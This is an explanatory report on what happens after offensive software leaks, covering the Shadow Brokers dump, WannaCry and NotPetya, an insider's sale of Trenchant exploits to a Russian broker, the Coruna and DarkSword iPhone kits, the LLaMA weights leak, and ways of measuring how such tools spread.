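# What happens to dangerous software capabilities after they leak

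## What can leak, and how its spread is measured

Restricted software leaks when it reaches people its owner did not choose, whether by theft, sale, accident or publication. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, a hacking tool of the US National Security Agency (NSA). A month later EternalBlue helped the WannaCry ransomware, a program that encrypts files and demands payment, reach more than 300,000 computers in 150 countries, by the count in Baram's *The Theft and Reuse of Advanced Offensive Cyber Weapons* (2018). In March 2026 a version of DarkSword, a tool for breaking into iPhones, appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub. Up to a quarter of all iPhones were then still running the generation of iOS it attacks, according to CyberScoop's *DarkSword’s GitHub leak threatens to turn elite iPhone hacking into a tool*. In March 2023 someone posted a link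 on the message board 4chan to download LLaMA, a language model that Meta had offered only to researchers it approved case by case. Copies quickly spread across the internet, CyberScoop reported at the time.

The three have little in common technically. EternalBlue does one narrow thing to one family of computers, while LLaMA produces text on any subject. But in each case, strangers got a working copy that the owner could not take back, and the harm they could do with it depended on what else they had.

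### What each kind of software gives its holder

Attack tools start from a vulnerability, a flaw in software that lets someone do what its makers did not intend. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a vulnerability. Some targets require an exploit chain, such as DarkSword, which uses several exploits in sequence. A vulnerability is called a zero-day until the software's maker releases a patch, an update that removes the vulnerability from every device that installs it. An exploit that depends on a zero-day vulnerability is also called a zero-day. Lin, in *Governance of Information Technology and Cyber Weapons*, divides a cyber weapon into penetration, which gets the attacker in, and payload, which does the final work, such as stealing data or encrypting files.

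Someone who obtains a working exploit skips the expensive research and can try the code at once. They still have to find an unpatched target, may need a payload, and must know something about the system they are attacking. Lin stresses that without accurate, detailed and timely information about the target, a weapon may have no effect at all. A criminal after ransom needs less of this information than a state that wants to wreck one particular plant, because the criminal can attack any of a million similar machines. Max Smeets, who studies cyber conflict at ETH Zurich, gives the standard example in Hear This Idea's *Max Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons*. Before the Stuxnet worm destroyed about a thousand Iranian uranium centrifuges, the United States and Israel, which reputedly created it, mapped the enrichment plant and rebuilt its equipment to test the code. A thief with a perfect copy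 of the worm would still have lacked the replica and the nuclear engineers.

In an article for War on the Rocks, Smeets writes that a military hacking force needs people, exploits, a toolset, infrastructure and an organisation, and he ranks people first. A leak provides exploits and tools, but the recipient must supply the rest. A criminal gang, however, can make do with much less than a military force.

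Malware is software made to do harm, and its source code is the human-readable text that programmers turn into the finished program. People who can program can read leaked source code, fix it, change it and combine it with other code. It is nearly useless to anyone else unless the leak includes a builder, a program that lets its user produce customised, ready-to-use copies of the malware by choosing options instead of programming. Both groups still need a way into victims' machines and, if they aim to extort money, a way to collect it.

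AI adds two further kinds of capability that can leak. One is the attack scaffold. A scaffold, or harness, is software that gives a model tools, memory and a working loop so that it can act as an agent, carrying out a long task without a person directing each step. An attack scaffold is built to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems, whether for authorised testing or for crime. It doesn't include a model, so whoever obtains it must supply one, either by paying an AI company for access or by running an open-weight model, which is one whose developer has published its weights for anyone to download. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that when attackers must send their requests to an AI company's servers, the company can monitor them, restrict them and keep logs for investigators. An old scaffold may become more powerful when a better model comes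 out, provided the two are still compatible, whereas exploits tend to become less useful with age.

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training, and anyone with the weights and adequate hardware can run the model. They can use it out of its developer's sight and fine-tune it (train it further) for any purpose. The hardware needed varies widely. gHacks' *Brace for impact* reproduced a message from a user who, within a day or so of the LLaMA leak, had the smallest version running in about 22 gigabytes of graphics memory, which a single high-end gaming card can supply. The most capable systems depend on expensive chips in large data centres, as *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* notes. Stolen frontier weights would therefore be of most immediate use to a government or a large company. The same paper also warns that a model trained on documents an organisation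 keeps in separate compartments brings them together, so copying the model would be similar to stealing everything in its training data.

### How software gets out

In a theft, an outsider breaks in or an insider takes a copy. In private resale, a customer, broker or reseller passes a tool on to buyers its maker never approved. An Atlantic Council brief of March 2026, listed on the council's page *Conflict, Risk, and Tech*, describes brokers and resellers as essential connectors in the trade in offensive tools and their opacity as a gap in current policy. In an accidental exposure, the owner leaves software where outsiders can reach it. In a public dump, someone other than the owner publishes the material. In an open release, the developer publishes it deliberately.

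A single collection of tools may pass through more than one of these. De Tomas Colatin, in *The Shadow Brokers publishing the NSA vulnerabilities (2016)*, records two explanations for how the NSA's tools got out: an intruder compromised a server the agency used for its attacks, or an employee left the tools exposed on a remote computer. The Shadow Brokers then held an auction and published material. Nobody outside the investigation can be sure which explanation is right.

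The harm from a leak often depends less on how the software got out than on who ends up with it and whether defenders know. A private sale may add one competent user and give no warning to the maker of the vulnerable software. A public dump makes the leaked software available to any criminal who looks for it, but also to the maker of the vulnerable software and to security companies. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* makes this point about hacking forums and shared tool suites, where defenders can watch what attackers exchange and adapt to it. Whether a public dump does more harm than a private sale therefore depends largely on how fast defenders can act on what they learn.

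Deliberate open releases provide some of the best evidence about leaks. Leaks are rare, particularly leaks of AI software, and their dates are often unclear, whereas developers frequently publish security tools and model weights on known dates. A researcher can therefore start from a release and track what followed, rather than work backwards from a disaster. Attackers also have no reason to care how a useful tool became available. According to *Obtain Capabilities*, an entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attacker behaviour, adversaries "may buy, steal, or download software tools". Duque Anton, Fraunholz and Schneider (2020), in *Investigating the Ecosystem of Offensive Information Security Tools*, likewise observe that criminals often use freely available security tools. They found several well-established tools for the early phases of an attack, but little variety for what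 comes after the initial breach.

Open releases are an imperfect guide to leaks. A developer who publishes a tool usually includes instructions and fixes problems later, while a leaked copy may be incomplete and has nobody to maintain it, so open releases probably exaggerate how easily newcomers could use a leak. But developers choose what to publish, so the most dangerous software is the least likely to appear in a sample of open releases. The users may also differ. *Runaway LLaMA*, a commentary on the 2023 leak, complained that bad actors would use the leaked model while conscientious researchers would respect Meta's copyright. If so, a leak attracts fewer people than an open release of the same software, and a larger share of them mean harm.

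### Why copies spread

A thief who copies software leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice the theft as they would a missing missile. De Tomas Colatin cites reports that the Shadow Brokers' material left the NSA's control in 2013, three years before the group's first announcement. Outsiders cannot watch a stockpile grow either, because, as *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* notes, attack code does not show up in satellite pictures. The paper adds that cyber capabilities are cheap to develop compared with planes or tanks, and even cheaper to reproduce. One holder with an internet connection can supply everyone else and lose only exclusivity.

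Baram argues that reusing stolen tools costs less than finding new vulnerabilities, because the thief avoids long and expensive research, and that weaker states and non-state groups stand to gain most. This argument is sound but incomplete. Lin points out that an attack usually reveals the vulnerability it exploits, and that the same weapon may fail once the victim repairs the flaw. Copies of an exploit are easy to make, but a single patch disarms all of them wherever people install it. Source code and model weights have no equivalent, since no update to the world's computers removes what a copied model can do.

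### Four measures of spread

Time to first misuse is the number of days between a tool's publication and the first documented harmful use by someone new. The security industry publishes similar-sounding figures that measure different things. Google's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) puts the mean "time to exploit" for 2025 at an estimated minus seven days, and Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives earlier values of 63 days in 2018 and minus one in 2024. These figures count the days from a patch's release to the first exploitation of the vulnerability by anyone, including the people who discovered it. The mean is negative because attackers with zero-days often strike before a patch exists, so it does not show how quickly someone new misuses a published tool. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, counts from the vulnerability's entry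 in the public catalogue and reports a median of 120 days for 2025 and 80 for the first half of 2026.

Time to first misuse is also flawed, because documentation lags behind events. If the first attack went unnoticed, the recorded delay is longer than the true one.

Distinct users are people or groups, which are much harder to count than infected machines. Before WannaCry, one of the tools in the Shadow Brokers' dump had already infected more than 400,000 computers, and Check Point Research could not say whether one attacker or several were responsible. Investigators can sometimes establish a minimum number of users by telling their campaigns apart. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) distinguished several commercial surveillance vendors and suspected state-sponsored groups this way. Their campaigns all took place from November 2025 onwards, before the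 tool reached GitHub.

A third measure is the number of derivatives, or separate versions made from the original. De Tomas Colatin reports that a variant of one of the NSA's exploits for Cisco equipment worked on newer versions of Cisco's software. For models, a derivative is typically a fine-tuned version, such as Alpaca, which Stanford researchers made by training LLaMA to follow instructions. For code projects, the usual unit is the fork, a separate copy that others can keep and change after the original is gone. Forks are easy to count, but many are never changed, so the count can overstate how many modified versions exist.

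The last measure is how long the tool stays useful. In *A Matter of Time* Smeets argues that cyberweapons differ from other weapons in how temporary their ability to cause harm is. That period need not be short. *Towards Realistic Threat Modeling* (2018) reports that about 600 days pass before attackers replace one set of exploits with another at scale. Use of a tool can also decline without any single patch disabling it. Cobalt Strike, a commercial product for authorised security testing that criminals adopted, appeared in more than a quarter of the investigations by Google's Mandiant unit in 2021 and in 2 percent in 2025. For AI, a related measure is lead time, which is how long a closed capability stays ahead of what anyone can obtain openly. After that, stealing the capability gives a thief little beyond what is already free to download.

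### The leaks that nobody studies

All four measures rely on investigated cases, and investigators focus on leaks that did damage. Researchers have written a lot about WannaCry and nothing about leaked tools that nobody used, so the famous cases make leaks look more dangerous than they usually are.

Figures on published exploits suggest how large this distortion could be. Condon (2026), in *Introducing the 2026 VulnCheck Exploit Intelligence Report*, counts more than 14,000 exploits for over 10,000 vulnerabilities catalogued in 2025. Her company, VulnCheck, added 884 vulnerabilities to its list of those with known exploitation that year, and 47.7 percent of them, or about 420, were from 2025. Even if all 420 had published exploit code, only about 4 percent of the vulnerabilities with such code would be known to have been exploited. The true share for working code is probably higher, since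 much of the AI-generated material in the count was broken or fake, and some attacks will come to light later. Wide use is rarer still. *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026) cites a finding that only 6 percent of exploited vulnerabilities ever affected more than one organisation in a hundred. Malware source code may follow the same pattern. *SourceFinder* (2020) assembled 7,504 malware repositories from GitHub, using a search method that was correct about 89 percent of the time, and most of them surely did not give rise to famous attacks.

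Secret reuse distorts the record in the opposite direction. Symantec's *Buckeye* found that a hacking group had NSA tools at least a year before the Shadow Brokers published theirs. The group, which others link to the Chinese government, had used them since 2016 "without anyone noticing", a Symantec director said in CBS News' *Hackers linked to China repurposed NSA's cyberweapons, report says*. Check Point's *Jian* describes a tool that a different China-linked group was using by 2015. Defenders caught it in 2017, but researchers only later recognised it as a copy of an American tool. In cases like these, there is no clear date from which to measure the time to first misuse, and the recorded number of users stays at zero until someone looks through old files.

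The two errors affect different quantities, so they do not cancel out. Leaving out unused tools inflates the estimated harm of an average leak, while leaving out secret users makes spread look slower and narrower than it was. Better data on hidden exploits would help. The research organisation RAND once obtained a private collection of zero-day exploits, which had an average life expectancy of 6.9 years. But Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* explains that the collection was small and possibly unusual. The collection also could show only when a vulnerability became public, not how often a rival service had found the same one and kept it secret.

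## Stolen tools that pass quietly from one owner to another

When someone sells a stolen hacking tool privately, the buyer wants the tool to keep working and the seller wants to avoid prison, so neither has reason to announce the deal. The public learns about this trade mainly from criminal cases and from researchers who catch a tool in use. The most detailed court record concerns Peter Williams, an Australian who rose to run Trenchant, the division of the US defence contractor L3Harris that sells exploits to the US government and a few of its allies.

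### The manager who sold his employer's exploits

Williams worked for the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's counterpart to the NSA, before joining one of the firms that became Trenchant. He used his access to the company's secure network to steal at least eight exploit components between April 2022 and August 2025, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. He sold them to a Russian broker under contracts worth up to $4 million in cryptocurrency, of which he received $1.3 million.

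The journalist Kim Zetter (2025) reports the terms of these deals from the court papers in *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer*. Williams sold the first tool for about $240,000, signed a $2 million contract for another in December 2023, and agreed to a last sale, for $500,000, in June 2025. The broker paid part of the price after confirming that the code worked, and owed him more if it kept working. Williams also agreed to provide at least three months of support for $10,000 a month.

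A private leak may reach far fewer people than a public dump, but it can leave them much better equipped, because the seller may agree to keep the exploits working. The Russian broker had such an agreement with a supplier inside the company that made the exploits. People who download a dumped exploit have to fix it themselves when a patch breaks it.

The Justice Department puts the company's loss at $35 million. According to Zetter's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*, that number began as Williams's own estimate. He told the FBI that just two of the eight items were worth about that much. Prosecutors asked the court to make him repay all of it. In May 2026 the judge instead ordered him to pay $10 million on top of the $1.3 million he already owed, Zetter reports in *Trenchant Exec Who Sold Zero Days to Russian Buyer Ordered to Pay*. The companies' own evidence about their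 losses remains under seal.

These figures all measure money that Trenchant and L3Harris lost, not harm to the people whose devices were attacked. The public record contains almost nothing about that harm. In the US Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*, the US attorney said that the exploits "were likely used against numerous unsuspecting victims" but named none. Williams's lawyer replied that his client had picked the tools he thought least likely to cause harm, and that they were commercial products, not classified ones. Outsiders can't test either side's claims, because prosecutors have never said which phones or programs the tools attack.

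In October 2024, thirty months after the first sale, the FBI told Trenchant that a foreign broker had some of its code. Williams, who had just become general manager, oversaw the company's inquiry. According to Zetter's account of the court papers, the inquiry found no compromise of the secure network, apart from an unrelated lapse by a former employee. The company later fired a developer, who denies taking anything. The network had no connection to the internet, which is a good defence against outsiders but does little to stop theft by a senior employee, a risk that AI laboratories also face.

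Williams told the FBI that he had learned a South Korean broker had code he recognised as his own sale to the Russians. After this discovery, he sold the Russians at least one more tool. He delivered the last one in June 2025, days before he met FBI agents to discuss the theft, and confessed that August. The affair became public in October 2025.

On 24 February 2026, Judge Loren AliKhan sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison. According to the US Department of Justice, Williams acknowledged harming the intelligence services of the United States and Australia. Prosecutors did not accuse Trenchant or L3Harris of wrongdoing, according to CyberScoop's *Ex-L3Harris executive sentenced to 87 months in prison for selling zero-day exploits*.

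### Operation Zero and its customers

The buyer was Operation Zero, a St Petersburg company owned by Sergey Zelenyuk. It has traded in exploits since 2021 and markets them to customers outside NATO, including foreign intelligence agencies, according to The Record's *US sanctions Russian exploit broker for buying cyber tools*. In September 2023 it advertised payments of between $200,000 and $20 million for certain mobile phone exploits. It does not tell software makers about the vulnerabilities it buys, and US officials say its customers are free to use the exploits for any attack, including ransomware.

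On the day of the sentencing, the US Treasury and State Department imposed sanctions on Zelenyuk, his company and several associates, including an alleged member of Trickbot, a Russian criminal gang whose attacks have cost victims billions of dollars. The Treasury said the alleged Trickbot member had previously worked with Operation Zero, but did not say on what. In a statement covered by MeriTalk, it also said the broker had resold the stolen Trenchant tools to at least one unauthorised user, whom the government has not named. The Trickbot connection shows how close the broker was to organised crime, but it does not show that criminals received Trenchant's code.

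According to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026), the State Department used a law against trade-secret theft that it had never applied before. The sanctions freeze any property the targets hold in the United States and generally forbid Americans to do business with them, but they do not recover the stolen code. A Russian company that sells to non-NATO governments probably has little American property or business to lose. Zelenyuk has apparently also founded a company in the United Arab Emirates to get around US sanctions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Former Defense Contractor Boss Gets 7+ Years for Selling Zero Days*, though the State Department sanctioned that company too.

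Uren (2025), who writes a newsletter on cyber policy, disagrees in *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia* with some activists who concluded that private companies should not make exploits at all. Uren argues that many agencies need exploits but are too small to develop them. The NSA won't lend them its own because it wants to keep a hard-won exploit secret for years, while the FBI may have to explain its methods in court after a single case. Uren therefore expects governments to keep buying from contractors and to press them for stricter checks on staff.

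The history of leaks mostly supports him. Moving the work into government would not have made it safe, since the Shadow Brokers' material came from the NSA. But contractors add places a tool can leak from, and Williams was not the first insider to come under suspicion. In 2018 an employee of the Israeli spyware company NSO Group allegedly stole source code and tried to sell it, a case the researcher John Scott-Railton recalled in Insurance Journal (2025).

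### One iPhone kit, three users in a year

The Williams papers describe the sellers' side of the trade and contain almost nothing about what buyers did. The users of Coruna, a kit for breaking into iPhones, are fairly well documented, but its sellers are unknown.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes a kit of 23 exploits that form five complete exploit chains. Together, the chains cover iPhones running every version of iOS from 13.0 (September 2019) to 17.2.1 (December 2023). Google first captured parts of the kit in February 2025, when a customer of an unnamed surveillance company was using it in what Google calls highly targeted operations.

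In the summer, Google found the same code on many hacked Ukrainian websites, including those of shops, local services and suppliers of industrial equipment. It attributes this campaign to a suspected Russian espionage group. The group attacked only selected iPhone users in one area.

By the end of the year the kit was on a very large set of fake Chinese websites, most of them about finance, which urged people to visit on an iPhone. Google attributes the sites to a financially motivated group operating from China. The group did not select its victims by location. Tens of thousands of devices may have been compromised, according to Slashdot's *A Possible US Government iPhone-Hacking Toolkit*, which summarises reporting by Wired. Nextgov's *Potential US-built hacking tools obtained by foreign spies and cybercriminals, research says* (2026) reports that the mobile security firm iVerify called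 this the "first known mass iOS attack".

The payload on the fake websites stole financial information and targeted cryptocurrency wallets. Google remarks that a surveillance company's payload would normally do something else. The exploits also contain detailed notes in native English, while the wallet-stealing modules write their logs in Chinese and include some comments that an AI model may have written. These differences suggest that the criminals kept the code that breaks into the phone, which takes rare skill to build, and added their own payload. However, Google recovered the complete kit only from this last group, so its report does not compare their payload with what the earlier users installed.

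None of the three users needed a zero-day to get into the phones. On 22 January 2024, about thirteen months before Google first saw Coruna, Apple fixed the browser vulnerability that the kit used against the newest iOS versions it covers. The browser vulnerabilities it used against older versions also had fixes. All the kit's known users in 2025 therefore relied on people who had not updated their phones.

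This may explain why the targeting widened. An exploit for a patched vulnerability is unlikely to work on a careful diplomat, who has probably installed the update, but it is still useful to a thief, who can rob anyone whose phone is out of date. Once an exploit has lost its value for espionage, its holder has a reason to sell it to criminals, who can afford it after the price has fallen. No public document gives a price for Coruna at any stage, so this explanation is a guess that fits the order of events.

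Google says it is "unclear" how the kit spread, but that the sequence suggests an active market in "second hand" zero-day exploits. Three groups with the same code could also have got it by theft, or through an intermediary who gave it away. The last group once deployed a debug version of Coruna, a testing build that left the developers' internal names for the exploits readable. Attackers rarely send such a version to victims, so the group more likely got it from someone close to the original files than by copying it from somebody else's attack.

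Google also warns that several groups have learned advanced techniques from the kit, which they can combine with newly found vulnerabilities. Updating a phone protects it from Coruna's existing exploits, but not necessarily from new ones that use the same techniques.

### Whether Coruna came from Trenchant

Soon after Google's report, the news site TechCrunch connected the two stories. The connection depends on two claims, about who wrote Coruna and how it got out, and the evidence is much stronger for one than for the other.

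Two former L3Harris employees told TechCrunch that Trenchant had developed Coruna at least in part. Both knew the company's iPhone tools and spoke anonymously. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked*, concludes from this that the kit is "definitely of US origin", but two anonymous statements cannot establish that. iVerify offers the employees' account some support, since it sees similarities to earlier tools from groups affiliated with the US government, according to The Hacker News (2026). iVerify's co-founder, Rocky Cole, also believes that English speakers wrote the original code.

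Kaspersky (2026), the Russian security company, traced the code further back, to Operation Triangulation, an espionage campaign against iPhones that it had exposed in 2023. It found that one of Coruna's exploits for the kernel, the core of the operating system, is an updated version of one from that campaign. Kaspersky is confident that the same author wrote the kernel exploits in both. Two of Coruna's kernel exploits date from after Triangulation was exposed, so the author had kept working. This is good evidence that Coruna grew out of an established professional project, but it does not show who paid for that project.

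Williams may have sold Coruna, and it may have reached Russia through him, but Schneier presents this as speculation and it remains unconfirmed. The dates fit, since Williams was selling to a Russian broker from 2022 and a suspected Russian group was using the kit by the summer of 2025. But the first user Google saw was the customer of a surveillance company, and Google has named neither. Williams sold eight items and Coruna contains 23 exploits, but this mismatch doesn't rule out the claim, because Trenchant sold its products both as single components and as bundles, so the eight items could have held many more than eight exploits.

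The code therefore plausibly came from Trenchant, and it may have leaked through Williams, though that is unproven. If the former employees are right and Williams was not the source, that is worse for Trenchant, because its code would have leaked in some other way that nobody has yet found.

### How a Chinese group came to have NSA tools

In the oldest of these cases, the owner may have lost a tool without any theft. Symantec discovered that a group it calls Buckeye had NSA tools before the Shadow Brokers published them. The discovery is based on an attack in Hong Kong on 31 March 2016. An hour later, the group used the same exploit tool against an educational institution in Belgium. Researchers have linked Buckeye to China's Ministry of State Security, according to SecurityWeek's *Chinese Hackers Used NSA Tool a Year Before Shadow Brokers Leak*.

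The Shadow Brokers published the tools on 14 April 2017, according to CERT-EU (2019), the European Union's computer emergency team. *Leaked NSA Hacking Tools* (Schneier, 2019) puts the Chinese head start at fourteen months, but by Symantec's dates it was about twelve and a half.

Buckeye installed a variant of DoublePulsar, the NSA's backdoor, which is a program that gives an intruder continuing access to a computer. Particular programmers wrote DoublePulsar, so Buckeye is very unlikely to have ended up with a version of it by coincidence. Buckeye might have independently found the vulnerability it shared with the NSA, since teams that search the same software sometimes find the same flaw. It clearly had the skill, because its exploit tool combined that vulnerability with a second one that it appears to have found itself.

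Theft is more credible. Buckeye could have broken into a badly protected NSA server, or an insider could have given it the tools. Symantec considers both less likely, based on the technical evidence. Buckeye never used FuzzBunch, a program for managing these tools, which the Shadow Brokers later published, so it seems to have had only a few pieces of the collection. Its version of DoublePulsar also supported newer versions of Windows than the published version did, which suggests that it did not come from the Shadow Brokers' copy. Neither point rules out a small, separate theft.

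Symantec favours the explanation that Buckeye observed an NSA attack, recorded the network traffic, and built its own version of the tools from it. This explains why the management program was missing, since an attacker has no need to send it to a victim, and why Buckeye delivered the backdoor with its own exploit tool. Symantec's press statement, which appears in Scoop's *Buckeye group used Equation Group tools pre-Shadow Brokers*, treats this as the first case the company had seen of a group recovering tools that had been used against them. The full report is more cautious and calls this one possibility. Schneier thought nobody had any idea what had happened. Capture seems the best explanation, but it is far from certain.

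If this explanation is right, secure storage alone can't always keep a tool from leaking. An agency can guard its own copy perfectly and still give one away whenever it attacks a target that can record and study the attack. The more often it uses a tool against skilled opponents, the more chances they have to copy it.

By September 2016, Buckeye had extended its version of the tool to work on more versions of Windows. Known Buckeye activity stopped in mid-2017, and US prosecutors indicted three alleged members that November. But somebody kept using the tool with different malware until at least September 2018. The newest copy Symantec saw dates from 23 March 2019, eleven days after Microsoft patched the second of the two vulnerabilities. Symantec could not say whether Buckeye was still operating or had passed the tool on.

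Buckeye's victims were also worse off than Coruna's. In 2016 Microsoft had patched neither vulnerability, so even administrators who installed every update had no protection against them.

### How much a publication date can miss

In each of these cases, a long time passed between the tool's first known transfer to a new owner and when the public heard of it.

| Tools | First known sale or use | Public disclosure | Gap |
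|---|---|---|---|
| Trenchant's exploits | April 2022 | October 2025 | 42 months |
| Coruna | February 2025 | March 2026 | 13 months |
| NSA tools, to their publication | March 2016 | April 2017 | 12 months |
| NSA tools, to the report on Buckeye | March 2016 | May 2019 | 37 months |

The Coruna figure may include some authorised use, since the surveillance company's customer could have been a legitimate buyer. If the Russian campaign is the first real case of spread, the gap is six to nine months. The other figures in the table are probably too short, because each starting date is only the earliest that investigators found. Researchers have few chances to see a tool that spies use sparingly, so Coruna might have stayed hidden even longer if it had not reached a group that put it on a great many websites.

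Time to first misuse is measured from publication, so it does not show how long a tool had already been circulating. An attack in the first days after a dump may come from attackers who already had the tool, as the groups using DarkSword did before it reached GitHub. Publication gives them a reason to use it quickly, before people install the patches.

Three cases that came to light cannot show how often stolen tools circulate privately before they become public, and some may well become public without doing so. But an owner seldom knows whether its tool is circulating privately. If it suspects a leak but waits for a public dump before warning the maker of the vulnerable software, any private buyers can use the tool in the meantime against people who have no patch to install.

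## How quickly published attack code is put to use

A public dump has a known date, which a private sale usually lacks, so researchers can count the days until a new attacker uses the code. In the three best-documented dumps of working exploits, this took a week or less. One of them was the NSA leak, whose code was in use well before the WannaCry attack, which came four weeks after the leak.

### The Shadow Brokers' dump of April 2017

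The Shadow Brokers first appeared in August 2016, when they published NSA tools for attacking firewalls made by Cisco and other companies. They offered to sell a larger collection for one million bitcoins. Later they cut the price to 10,000 bitcoins and offered to release the tools to everyone if the public raised that amount together. They never received the money. After several smaller releases, the group published the password to its encrypted archive, according to the security company Rapid7.

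The group did this on Friday 14 April 2017, according to CERT-EU and Check Point Research's *BROKERS IN THE SHADOWS* (2017). Rapid7 writes "Friday, April 15", but the 15th was a Saturday. Silicon UK gives 7 April, which would lengthen every delay by a week.

Rapid7 told its customers that the situation was less dire than it had first seemed. None of the exploits was a zero-day, and Microsoft had patched four of the vulnerabilities a month earlier. But Rapid7 warned that three exploits would keep working against old systems that no longer received updates, and that criminals were adopting new exploits faster than they used to. It expected wider attacks before long, though they had probably already started.

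On 18 April, four days after the dump, the security testers Below0Day scanned the internet for DoublePulsar, the NSA backdoor that attackers installed with EternalBlue and related exploits. Below0Day's *DoublePulsar Global Implants* (2017) reports about 30,626 infected computers that day and 56,586 on 21 April. BinaryEdge, a Swiss firm, counted 106,410 on the 21st and 183,107 on the 24th, according to SC Magazine. The Register (2017) reported on the 21st that a scan by the researcher Robert Graham had found only about 41,000. By 26 April other researchers put the total above 344,000.

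Counts from about the same day differ by a factor of more than two, even though Below0Day and BinaryEdge used the same detection script. No single total is very reliable, and experts told CyberScoop that the scans were slow and missed machines. The growth figures are more reliable because each firm compared its own scans. Below0Day's count rose by 85 percent in three days, and BinaryEdge's rose by 72 percent, or roughly 25,000 computers a day.

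New people were using the tool by 21 April at the latest, and very likely by the 18th. The scan of 18 April does not prove the earlier date on its own, because Below0Day had no count from before the dump, and the NSA or the Chinese group Buckeye could have infected some of those machines earlier. But another 26,000 computers were infected over the next three days, and spies who want to stay hidden do not infect that many so quickly. Check Point, which watches its own customers' networks, also dates the first large wave of attacks to the 21st.

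Many of these users seem to have had little skill. Dan Tentler, a security consultant, told The Register that amateurs around the world had picked up the tools over the Easter weekend and infected everything they could reach. He called the result "a bloodbath". Tentler's company was selling a clean-up service for DoublePulsar, so he had a reason to sound alarmed. But BinaryEdge also judged that the tool took little technical skill to use.

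The makers of AES-NI, a ransomware family that first appeared in February 2017, before the Shadow Brokers leak, later released a version they called "NSA EXPLOIT EDITION". They demanded 1.5 bitcoins from each victim, then worth about $1,900. Trend Micro's *Malware Using Exploits from Shadow Brokers Leak Reportedly in the Wild* (2017) puts the peak of the ransomware's activity at around the week of 17 to 24 April. That peak was modest. The ransomware was reported to use the leaked exploits, but this was not proved, and the name may have been partly advertising.

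### The worms that came later

WannaCry began spreading on 12 May 2017, 28 days after the dump, according to *Homeland Security Advisor Tom Bossert Discusses Global Ransomware Attack* (2017), a page from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence. WannaCry was a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine without anyone's help. The US government later blamed North Korea for it.

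The usual count for WannaCry is more than 300,000 computers, but a second count measures connections to its kill switch, a web address that stopped new copies of the worm when they reached it. Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher who writes as MalwareTech, had registered the address. His *Note on WannaCry Infection Count Accuracy* (2017) reports that it had received 416,989 connections by 19 May, nearly all from infections that the switch had halted. Connections are not the same as computers, and the two figures may overlap, but WannaCry would clearly have locked many more machines if Hutchins had not found the switch.

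Tom Bossert, the president's homeland security adviser, wrote that the WannaCry attack "cost billions" (Fortune, *White House Says North Korea Is ‘Directly Responsible’*, 2017). He said at a White House briefing (2017) that victims who paid the ransom did not get their computers back.

On 18 May, six days after WannaCry, Check Point saw EternalRocks, a suite that combined several of the Shadow Brokers' tools and took control of computers for use in future attacks. NotPetya followed on 27 June, 74 days after the dump. It looked like ransomware, but its makers had provided no real way to recover the files, so in practice it destroyed them. The British and American governments attributed it to Russia, which denied responsibility and pointed out that Russian computers had been hit too.

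The White House estimated the damage from NotPetya at $10 billion. The shipping company Maersk spent up to $300 million replacing tens of thousands of computers and servers, according to Fortune (2018). Six of NotPetya's largest victims reported losses of about $2.3 billion between them, including $870 million at the drug company Merck. Most of the estimate therefore consists of other victims' losses, which outsiders cannot easily check.

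The leak can't be blamed for all of NotPetya's $10 billion in damage. According to bad.technology's *NotPetya Wiper Disguised as Ransomware Causes $10 Billion in Global Damage*, the malware entered its first victims through a tampered update to Ukrainian accounting software and then spread with the help of EternalBlue. It could also spread using passwords it collected along the way, so it reached computers that had Microsoft's patch. Without the leaked exploit the attack would have been smaller, but nobody can say by how much.

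The 28 and 74 days are how long it took someone to prepare a very large attack. Other people were using the same tools during that whole time.

### DarkSword, nine years on

DarkSword already had several users when it leaked. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw one group use it against people in Saudi Arabia in early November 2025. Later that month it was used in Turkey, in a campaign connected with PARS Defense, a Turkish surveillance company, and in January 2026 another PARS Defense customer used it in Malaysia. From December, a suspected Russian espionage group that had earlier used Coruna was placing it on hacked Ukrainian websites. Google published these findings on 18 March 2026.

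A working version was public on GitHub within a week, on about 22 or 23 March. *New 'DarkSword' Leak Puts Millions of iPhones at Risk After Initial Attack* (Jungco, 2026) summarised the news on the 24th. Greg Lesnewisch of the email security company Proofpoint said that this version came directly from one of the websites the Russian group was using in its attacks. The group had thus exposed the tool by using it, much as the NSA may have done with the tools that Buckeye rebuilt.

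On 26 March, three or four days after the GitHub leak, Proofpoint saw a burst of emails from TA446, a hacking group that researchers link to Russia's Federal Security Service. The emails were disguised as invitations to a discussion at the Atlantic Council. One went to Leonid Volkov, a Russian opposition politician, and others to governments, think tanks, universities, banks and law firms. Proofpoint considered this a much wider set of targets than TA446 usually chooses (The Hacker News, 2026). Until then Proofpoint had not seen anyone use DarkSword in the wild, according to Security Affairs' *Russia-linked APT TA446 uses DarkSword exploit to target iPhone users* (2026).

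The evidence that these emails led to DarkSword is good but indirect. When Proofpoint's automated system followed a link, it received a harmless PDF, probably because the attackers' server directed only iPhones to the exploit. Proofpoint relied instead on two findings described in SecurityWeek's *Russian APT Star Blizzard Adopts DarkSword iOS Exploit Kit* (Star Blizzard is another name for TA446). Someone had uploaded a piece of DarkSword that pointed to a domain Proofpoint already associated with TA446, and a public scanning service had recorded that domain serving most of the kit, although researchers did not see one necessary part of the exploit chain. Nobody knows whether any of the attacks succeeded. Proofpoint says it blocked every message to its own customers.

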